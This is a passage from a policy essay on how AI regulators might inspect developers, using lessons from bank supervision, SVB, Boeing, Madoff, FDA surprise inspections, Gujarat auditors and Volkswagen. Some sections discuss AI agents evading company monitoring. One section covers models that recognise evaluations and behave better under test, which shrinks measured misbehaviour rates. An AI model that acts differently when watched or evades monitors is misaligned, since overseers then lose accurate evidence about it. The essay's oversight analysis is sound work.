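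Officials can measure common failures by checking a small random sample of a company's records. If they check 300 randomly chosen alerts that staff dismissed, and all 300 dismissals were correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dismissals were wrong. But if the company dismissed 100,000 alerts that year, up to 1,000 of those decisions could still be wrong.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic found three breaches by its agents after reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. If each breach had involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one. To find rare and serious faults, officials need to search for warning signs, such as an agent connecting to an outside server, or hear from someone who knows where to look.

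A company's systems can also share faults. If one agent can evade the company's monitoring, other agents built on the same model probably can too, so when officials find a fault, they should give related systems higher priority for inspection. A complaint about a released chatbot may therefore be a good reason to inspect an internal system that runs on the same model, even though no outsider could have complained about that system.

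A risk score is harder to build when there are few companies. Johnson and colleagues had more than 16,000 cases in which OSHA listed a workplace and used the lottery to decide whether to inspect it. AI regulators have no comparable history, so their first risk lists will mostly be expert judgement expressed as numbers, and nobody yet knows whether the lists' hit rate will be closer to 20% or 5%.

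A lottery also needs a complete list to draw from, but the company usually writes the list, and an official can't pick an internal model that the company left out. To check for omissions, she can compare the list with a second source, such as records of who used the company's computers, much as METR's investigators used OpenAI's message board to look for missing transcripts. She should also draw the sample herself, after the company has handed over the list, so that the company can't steer her towards its tidiest records.

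### What a random share costs

Officials should choose some inspections at random even if they have a good risk list and careful complainants. In the example, an inspection from the list finds 0.16 faults on average and a random one finds 0.04. Moving one of the ten inspections from the list to a lottery therefore reduces the faults found each year from 1.6 to 1.48, or by 7.5%. In return, the regulator starts to learn how common faults are among systems that neither complaints nor the list would have led it to inspect.

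The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks about 15,000 tax returns a year for audit at random within groups based on income and tax credits. It uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of its risk scores. It chooses other returns to audit by risk, to collect money.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment across all returns. They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

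| How the method chose audits | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53% |
| All by predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 37% |
| 90% by predicted risk, 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 38% |

The 10% random share cut the bias by more than half and reduced the money recovered by about 5%. That loss is uncertain, because the margins of error for the three risk-based methods overlap.

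In the weighted lottery, every return has some chance of an audit, but riskier returns have a higher chance. The analyst then corrects for the uneven odds by counting a return with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten returns, and one with a one-in-two chance as two. The estimate is right on average, but it varied much more between simulations than the other methods' estimates did. An agency that does few inspections would need several years of results before it could rely on the estimate.

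A small AI regulator would have the same difficulty. If it inspected one random system a year and found no faults in ten years, it could rule out only fault rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. It would learn much faster by randomly sampling records within companies, where a single visit can cover hundreds of alerts or test runs. When sampling whole systems, it could choose mainly internal ones, since it already learns something about released ones from complaints.

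Random inspections also burden companies that have done nothing wrong, a long-standing objection from critics of random tax audits. More than half of the fully random audits in the simulation found almost nothing. A developer with a sound model could fairly complain about losing a week of its engineers' time to bad luck. A regulator could start by asking for a random sample of existing records, which takes less of that time than a full evaluation of a randomly chosen model. Choosing about 10% of inspections at random would be a reasonable first guess, and officials could raise that share if random inspections kept turning up faults that the risk list had missed.

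## From finding to decision: banks, aircraft and investment fraud

Choosing the right file to inspect helps only if somebody acts on what it contains. An inspector who finds a problem has to record it, rate how serious it is and persuade her superiors, and the agency then has to act before the harm happens. A regulator can fail at any of these steps even if it has all the information it needs.

Banks offer the best evidence, because American supervisors have wide access to banks' internal information and economists have measured the results. In two other cases, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the regulator had the right to inspect but relied heavily on the company's own account.

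### How bank supervisors record and rate problems

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a team of supervisors to each large bank. Between formal examinations, the team carries out "continuous monitoring" by meeting managers, reading internal risk reports and talking to other regulators. The Federal Reserve also runs "horizontal" examinations, in which officials examine the same subject at several banks to compare them.

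When supervisors find a problem, they send the bank a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank usually has to propose a plan with a timetable. If the bank falls behind, supervisors can move on to a confidential agreement called a memorandum of understanding, then to public orders, fines or limits on the bank's growth.

Supervisors also rate each large bank every year. The main scale runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), with separate marks for areas including capital, management and *liquidity*, the ability to pay out cash when depositors ask. Ratings condense many observations into a judgement that senior officials can act on. They also make it harder for an agency to revise its assessment, because an official who wants to lower a rating has to explain what has changed since the last one.

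### Banks that get more attention

Supervisors spend more time on large and troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. The same bank could therefore get much more attention if its headquarters were in St Louis rather than New York.

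Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. Banks in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. The researchers matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

In a 2019 draft of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues report that bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the top-ranked banks than at the other banks. The top-ranked banks also had steadier earnings, especially in downturns, while growing about as fast and making about as much profit. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9% to 10% drop in earnings volatility. The researchers equate that with an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses.

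The researchers could not rule out other advantages of being the biggest bank in a district, such as weaker competition. The comparison also excluded the very largest banks because they had no equivalents elsewhere. The researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has an interest in the answer.

### A district that lost its supervisors

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision of some savings and loan associations almost stopped. These associations, or "thrifts", mostly took deposits and lent money for homes. In 1983 the regional body that supervised thrifts in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft, two field supervisors remained for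 almost 500 thrifts.

The move had nothing to do with the health of the thrifts, and federally chartered thrifts across the country followed the same rules. The researchers could therefore compare those in the district with those elsewhere:

- Risky property investments rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more as a share of assets, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets, so modest losses could ruin them.
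- Thrifts in the district grew 15% to 21% more and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger.
- The loss of supervision led to roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

Commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no similar increase in risk. In early 1986, 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other districts for six weeks, and the thrifts stopped taking on more risk. The estimate of 24 failures is less certain than the other findings, because the researchers inferred it from how the same kinds of risk had affected thrifts in other districts.

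In the thrift system, one group found problems and another acted on them. Examiners employed from Washington checked the books but could not demand corrections. Regional supervisors read the examiners' reports, visited thrifts and pressed boards to fix problems. The move mainly removed the supervisors, although the number of examinations per thrift also fell by 28%. The damage suggests that examination reports do little good unless someone acts on them, but the study cannot fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations.

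Neither study proves that supervisors made better-informed decisions. As with workplace inspections, some of the benefit may have come from managers taking more care because somebody was watching.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had found many of its weaknesses. The bank held large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors, and had put much of the money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it was selling some of the bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

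The Federal Reserve's review of the failure shows what supervisors knew:

| Date | What supervisors found or did | Days before the bank closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 May 2021 | They rate the bank's liquidity "strong" and everything else "satisfactory" | 676 |
| 2 November 2021 | A new team reports six weaknesses in how the bank manages liquidity | 493 |
| November 2021 | The team considers a downgrade, and officials decide to gather more evidence | About 480 |
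| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors report that the board, risk management and internal audit are all ineffective | 283 |
| 17 August 2022 | They downgrade the bank | 205 |
| 30 September 2022 | The bank's own stress test shows it about $23 billion short of cash over 90 days | 161 |
| 15 November 2022 | They issue their first formal finding on interest-rate risk, after noting problems in three annual examinations | 115 |
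| 1 December 2022 | They warn senior officials that liquidity would be the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | 99 |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed. One, from November 2021, was that its plans for raising emergency cash were unrealistic and not properly tested. When depositors ran, the bank could not borrow against its bonds quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* suggests that this may have contributed to the speed of the failure, though emergency cash might not have saved the bank.

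The review says supervisors could have sought an enforcement action in 2022 to limit the bank's risk-taking or bring in an independent reviewer. Once the stress tests showed a shortfall, they could also have ordered the bank to raise more cash immediately. In October the bank instead changed its assumptions, which cut the cash it needed in the 30-day test by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to evaluate it in 2023.

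### Why the supervisors waited

Supervisors told the reviewers that from about 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required either. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not support it.

The old rating made this worse. The bank had grown from $71 billion to $211 billion in assets in two years, and it moved to a more experienced supervisory team in 2021. That team saw the problems within months but hesitated to overturn a "satisfactory" rating that colleagues had just issued. The bank was also still profitable, which reassured supervisors.

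Demanding more proof than a decision requires can make good information worthless. In the earlier example of a developer's test records, a flagged AI model has a 31% chance of being faulty. Delaying a model costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty one, so a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. If an official's superiors act only when a fault is more likely than not, they will act on none of her flags, and the records will be worth nothing instead of $2.8 million per model. If they accept her evidence but act in time on only half of the flags, the records will be worth $1.4 million per model.

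Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervisors had concentrated on processes and minor risks and had not ranked their findings by importance. The list of open findings partly supports this. Thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, while seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. But the six liquidity findings were about the right problem, and supervisors had 16 months to act on them. Poor priorities and slow escalation probably both contributed.

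The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. The cover letter to the review (Federal Reserve, 2023) also used the bank's failure to argue for stronger capital rules, so its author had a policy to defend. Still, the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) agreed that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, and noted that officials did not downgrade the bank until August 2022.

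Understaffing explains some of the early failures. When the bank was smaller, one examiner typically covered several subjects, such as liquidity, interest rates and investments. But by December 2022, 15 people supervised it full-time, nearly four times as many as the EU's AI Office has for each leading developer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and can examine a manufacturer's designs and tests. It also authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the review on its behalf. This saves public money and uses people who know the design, but the manufacturer pays them and wants the aircraft approved.

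A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In its 2020 report, the US House transportation committee described important facts that Boeing had not told the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

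The FAA also failed to share information among its own staff. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, so the people best placed to ask for a new safety assessment didn't know it was needed. That year the FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

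The FAA had a clear warning after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the crash, by which time many other countries had done so.

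Congress reformed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose details of safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve the company employees who act on the FAA's behalf. The law also bans managers from interfering with those employees' work. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

These reforms did not prevent a manufacturing failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The 2020 law dealt mostly with aircraft design. The FAA responded to the blowout by limiting production and putting more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again.

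### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while reporting trades he never made. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, received detailed complaints about him and examined his firm, but the fraud continued until he confessed in December 2008.

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff from 1992 onwards and conducted three examinations and two investigations without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme* (2009) explains how the agency missed the fraud, which it could have uncovered as early as 1992.

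The most detailed complaint said it was "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Inexperienced staff doubted the complaint almost immediately, according to the part of the report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *How the SEC Failed*. They spent most of their time examining whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had told their clients enough.

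Another team looked for front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change. Cooley's *Inspector general concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled* quotes the team's supervisor as explaining that this was "the area of expertise for my crew". The examiners pursued a question they knew how to answer instead of the better one in the complaints.

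Staff also relied on Madoff's own account of his trades. They could have checked it with the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of who holds which securities. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that a simple inquiry to one of several outside bodies could have exposed him immediately. Madoff said he was astonished that nobody followed up.

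The Washington Times (2009) reports that SEC officials caught Madoff in several lies but did not follow up, and that they turned down whistleblowers' offers of more evidence. A later review for the SEC found critical mistakes in nearly every aspect of its examinations of Madoff.

The officials had some reason to doubt the complaint, since Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange and many accusations against prominent people are false. But they could have checked it without believing it. When one request to an outside body can settle whether a huge fraud exists, even a small chance that the complaint is right justifies making it.

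### Capture

Many people attribute failures like these to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it oversees. Officials may hope for jobs at a company, come to share its staff's view of risk, or depend on its expertise because nobody at the agency can check its technical claims.

The best evidence on leniency comes from American banks that alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners of the same banks. The paper attributed the gap mainly to the states' greater concern for their local economies, and partly to differences in resources. It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks.

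Hirtle and colleagues also cite research showing that banks which switch between state and national supervision typically get a better rating from their new supervisor. This could mean that agencies compete for banks by being lenient, but some banks may switch because their business has already improved.

Corruption doesn't seem to explain the Madoff case. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the examinations or investigations, even though one SEC official had a romantic relationship with Madoff's niece.

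Aviation provides clearer evidence that a regulator depended on the company it oversaw and deferred to it. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it which parts of the design mattered. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the rudder cables.

Silicon Valley Bank is harder to classify because much of the pressure on supervisors came from policymakers who wanted a lighter burden on banks. They may have been serving the banks, or they may have sincerely believed that more lending would benefit the public. Either motive would affect an examiner with an alarming finding in much the same way.

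### Remedies that turn findings into action

Rotating supervisors between companies gives each company a fresh examination. Wills's longer paper on AI supervision lists rotation at least every five years, along with a waiting period before an official can join a company she supervised. The main drawback is that new supervisors know less about the company. But the officials who arrived in 1986 knew almost nothing about the individual thrifts and still stopped them from taking on more risk. Rotation also helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where a new team quickly found weaknesses in an area that the previous team had rated "strong", though the new team was not confident enough to act on them.

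A second review works only if the reviewers are independent of the first decision. Officials at the Federal Reserve's headquarters helped decide Silicon Valley Bank's ratings and also graded the regional staff who supervised it. In 2022 they rated the regional office's supervision of large banks "strong". According to the Federal Reserve's review, this double role may lead regional staff to defer to headquarters.

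Publishing findings lets outsiders see whether a regulator has followed up. The Federal Reserve normally keeps its findings confidential and released those about Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed. Earlier publication could have pushed officials to act, but it could also have started the run on the bank. An agency can reduce that danger by publishing after a delay, or by reporting how many serious findings are overdue for correction without naming the companies.

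A duty to act is the most direct remedy for delay, but its wording matters. Silicon Valley Bank's downgrade in August 2022 created a presumption that supervisors would take enforcement action. The presumption carried no deadline, and the resulting memorandum of understanding was still a draft when the bank closed 205 days after the downgrade. The duty also depended on the bank's rating, so when officials put off the downgrade in 2021, they also delayed the duty to act.

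An automatic trigger can miss the problem. Since 1991 American law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital stayed above those levels because the rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds.

A better rule would set a deadline when an inspector records a serious finding. By that date, the company would have to fix the problem or the agency would have to order a remedy. If the agency decided to wait, a named senior official would have to sign a written explanation. With a six-month limit, the agency would have had to decide on the liquidity findings of November 2021 by May 2022, ten months before the bank failed. Officials might respond by recording fewer serious findings, so an independent reviewer would also need to check a sample of inspectors' notes for problems that never became findings.

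The staff in the Madoff case needed someone who knew how to verify a trade. A deadline alone would not have been enough, because staff who did not understand the fraud could have closed the file on time with the wrong answer. Silicon Valley Bank's later supervisors had more relevant expertise, but nothing forced them to decide. An inspection power will improve a regulator's decisions only if the regulator has staff who can understand what they find and a rule that makes it act on those findings or explain why it has not.

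## How companies adapt to being inspected

Skilled staff and firm deadlines do little to help a regulator if a company has arranged what inspectors see. A company that expects an inspection can tidy up beforehand, hire a lenient examiner, design its product to pass the test, or stop writing down anything that would look bad.

### Tidying up before the visit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for Americans. It traditionally gave American plants little or no notice, but Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* reports that the agency has warned them weeks ahead since the start of the pandemic. Companies abroad, where investigators need visas, usually had weeks or months to prepare.

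In 2014 the FDA tried surprise inspections in India. Eban (2019), a journalist, describes the first, at a plant owned by Ranbaxy, which had pleaded guilty the year before to falsifying data about its drugs. The FDA had planned the inspection for a Monday, but its investigators came on the Sunday and found dozens of workers backdating training, laboratory and cleaning records, with a notebook that listed the documents they still had to forge. Another plant had perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist. Eban reports that the share of inspections given the FDA's worst grade, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60% under the programme. The FDA ended it in July 2015 without explaining why.

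A second pilot began in March 2022. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), "unannounced" inspections in this pilot came with 72 hours' notice or less, and announced ones with at least eight weeks' notice. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, reported on a comparison of the same Indian plants before and during the pilot. The odds of the worst grade were nearly 250% higher when inspections were unannounced. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, if 10% of announced inspections had ended in the worst grade, about 28% of unannounced ones would have.

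Comparing each plant with itself rules out differences between good and bad plants as an explanation, but advance notice was not the only thing that changed between visits. According to GAO, the FDA sent two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most earlier inspectors had worked alone. Two investigators would probably find more problems than one, even at a plant that was expecting them. Some plants may also have got worse between the two visits. The result also comes from a working paper. The FDA's own comparison should be more reliable, since it plans about 250 inspections of each kind in India and China, but the pilot was only about 61% complete in October 2025, according to Sweeney (2025). The FDA had already announced in May 2025 that it would use unannounced inspections more widely.

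Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), a summary of a press report, says that the share of Indian plants with the worst grade fell from 12% to 8% between 2015 and 2025, while the global share rose. These figures don't contradict Ball, because plants can improve over ten years and still look worse in surprise inspections.

Surprise visits also take more staff. With two investigators per visit instead of one, the same staff can make only half as many visits, so each visit has to uncover at least twice as many serious faults to be worthwhile. In the illustration above, each would uncover 2.8 times as many.

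An AI developer with weeks of notice could rerun a failed safety test until the model passed, or clear a backlog of neglected alerts. The European Commission has to set a deadline when it demands access to a model, so the company gets some warning. Officials can make that warning less useful by ordering the company to preserve its logs immediately and then choosing at random which past weeks to read. They can also compare *cryptographic fingerprints*, short codes that change if any part of a file changes, to check that they are testing the model customers use. The equivalent for medicines is to test the drugs themselves, as the Duke professor quoted by Duke Fuqua recommends. A factory can't prepare a tablet for inspection once somebody has bought it from a pharmacy.

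### Choosing a friendly examiner

In Gujarat, extra random inspections did little to reduce pollution, but changing who hired the auditors reduced it much more. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

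Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, many were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

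The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers picked the auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment:** the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund instead of money from the plant.
- **Back-checks:** independent engineers measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
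- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the study, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors there had put only 7% of plants over the legal limit. The engineers put 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention:

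| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on hiring more honest auditors.

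The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most exposed to the regulator's penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the drop at 28% and reports that Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random in 2015. J-PAL is the researchers' own network, so it is not a neutral source on their work.

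Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could keep the fee and also take a bribe. Auditors would still win business by being known as lenient if there were back-checks but no lottery. And an auditor chosen by lottery could not do the work if the fee did not cover its cost.

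If developers hire their own auditors under Illinois's audit law, SB 315, those auditors will face the same temptation as auditors in Gujarat. The temptation may be stronger, since a single frontier developer could provide much of an auditor's income. Requalification and rotation did not solve the problem in Gujarat. A better law would have the regulator assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

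Copying the rest of the reform would be harder. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms to choose from in each year of the experiment, while few organisations can examine a frontier model. A lottery among three or four of them, all hoping for other work from the same developers, would give less protection. Back-checks would also be harder, because no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate in the way an engineer can remeasure a factory's soot. Officials could still back-check the repeatable parts of an audit, such as a hacking test or a review of dismissed alerts. Those repeats could be more exact than Gujarat's, because a developer can preserve the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

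### Passing the test but not its purpose

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests with software that detected when its diesel cars were being tested. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a published driving pattern. The software detected the test from signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

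The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed Volkswagen's fraud while trying to show that diesel cars sold in America were clean. It hired engineers from West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them around California. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and they emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had passed the state regulator's laboratory tests.

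Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not bring their emissions within the limit. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. Outsiders found the discrepancy, but getting the explanation required a regulator with the power to block sales. Complaints would not have helped, since drivers could not tell how much nitrogen oxide their cars were emitting. In 2017 the European Union began to require emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory.

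AI models can recognise tests too, without being programmed to. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and often identified their exact purpose. Later in 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, said in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. By September, researchers had built a benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), to measure this ability.

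The effect on a regulator's figures could be large. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in real use, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, testing would show a rate of only 0.2%. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. This example is close to the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. But a developer may not know whether its model behaves differently in tests, so, unlike Volkswagen, it can mislead a regulator without intending to.

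For an AI model, the equivalent of a road test is a sample of its ordinary work. Officials could compare how often a model exceeds its permissions in tests with how often it does so in the logs of its internal use, which exist before the public can use the model. A large gap would be a warning. The logs are less useful for judging the most dangerous abilities, because ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to help someone make a weapon. Officials will still need artificial tests for those abilities, and should treat a clean result as weaker evidence than it appears to be.

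### Writing less down

Staff who know that officials may read a memo have a reason not to write it. At General Motors, for example, a 2008 presentation told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in documents. The car-safety regulator published the presentation in 2014, when it penalised the company for its late recall of an ignition switch. A lawyer GM hired to investigate found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

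Those employees probably feared lawsuits from injured drivers more than inspectors, since the regulator had never used its power to examine manufacturers' records. Companies would therefore also keep thin records under a system that relied entirely on complaints and lawsuits.

Heavier fines can encourage companies to make themselves harder to inspect, a behavior the economist Anthony Heyes studied in a theoretical paper from 1994. In an invented example, officials inspect a company in half of all years, an inspection finds a certain fault 80% of the time, and the fine is $100 million. The expected fine is 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million = $40 million a year. For $30 million a year, the company could have lawyers rewrite its reports and scatter its files, which would cut an inspection's chance of finding the fault to 30%. That would reduce the expected fine by only $25 million a year, so it isn't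 worth doing. If the fine were $200 million, the reduction would be $50 million a year, and the company would save money by doing it.

Suppose the government now doubles the fine to $200 million. Hiding the fault would save the company $50 million a year in expected fines, so the company pays to hide it. An inspector's chance of finding the fault then falls from 80% to 30%, and the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 million = $30 million, less than before the increase.

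Lawmakers can respond by requiring companies to keep records and punishing gaps in them. Fines for poor records seem to have led large American factories to report more of their injuries. A law on AI could require developers to keep the result of every safety test, including failed and abandoned ones, and the name of whoever dismissed each serious alert. Software can record much of this automatically, and developers need many of the same logs for their own engineering. It is harder to make engineers write down doubts they have decided to keep to themselves.

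The other answer is to make it safer to be candid, as American aviation has done since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

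The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension.

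Officials learn from these reports about near misses that left no wreckage or victims. The reports don't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to report, and some probably do so mainly to avoid a penalty. An AI regulator that copied the scheme would need a similar separation between the people who receive reports and the people who impose fines. Officials should not be able to fine a developer on the strength of an engineer's account of a near miss, but they should still be able to do so if the company's ordinary logs show a breach. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or serious harm.

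### Whether complaints are harder to manipulate

Companies also adapt to complaints, most easily by making people afraid to complain. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. That July, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

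American securities rules already forbid companies to obstruct people who want to contact the SEC. In January 2024 the SEC fined JPMorgan $18 million over agreements that kept some clients from freely contacting the agency. An AI law could include the same ban and cover every employee and contractor, not just the safety staff whom California's SB 53 protects. A ban does not remove the fear of being quietly dismissed or given a bad reference, and a company can punish someone without leaving written proof of the reason.

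Complaints are much harder to suppress when they come from many people outside the company. A plant manager with eight weeks' notice can prepare a laboratory for inspectors, but can't control how thousands of patients abroad respond to a drug. Ball and his colleagues found over 50% more reports of serious side effects for generic drugs made in India than for equivalent drugs made in the United States, and the gap was widest for older, less profitable drugs. The comparison assumes that people report side effects equally often wherever a drug was made. That is plausible, because American patients usually can't find out where their drugs were made.

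Those reports became informative only after a statistical comparison. Individual reports were easy to dismiss. Eban says senior FDA officials told a radio presenter that patients who complained about their generic drugs were having psychosomatic reactions. An AI regulator could similarly pool and compare complaints about different chatbots if it knew how many people used each one.

When only a few employees can see a fault, a company can pressure all of them not to complain, and the regulator may never learn that anyone wanted to speak. An inspector can make speaking safer by interviewing the whole team. If she interviews all 20 engineers, managers who later learn that somebody described a problem will not know who it was, as long as no manager or company lawyer sat in on the interviews.

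## Where laws from other sectors do not fit AI

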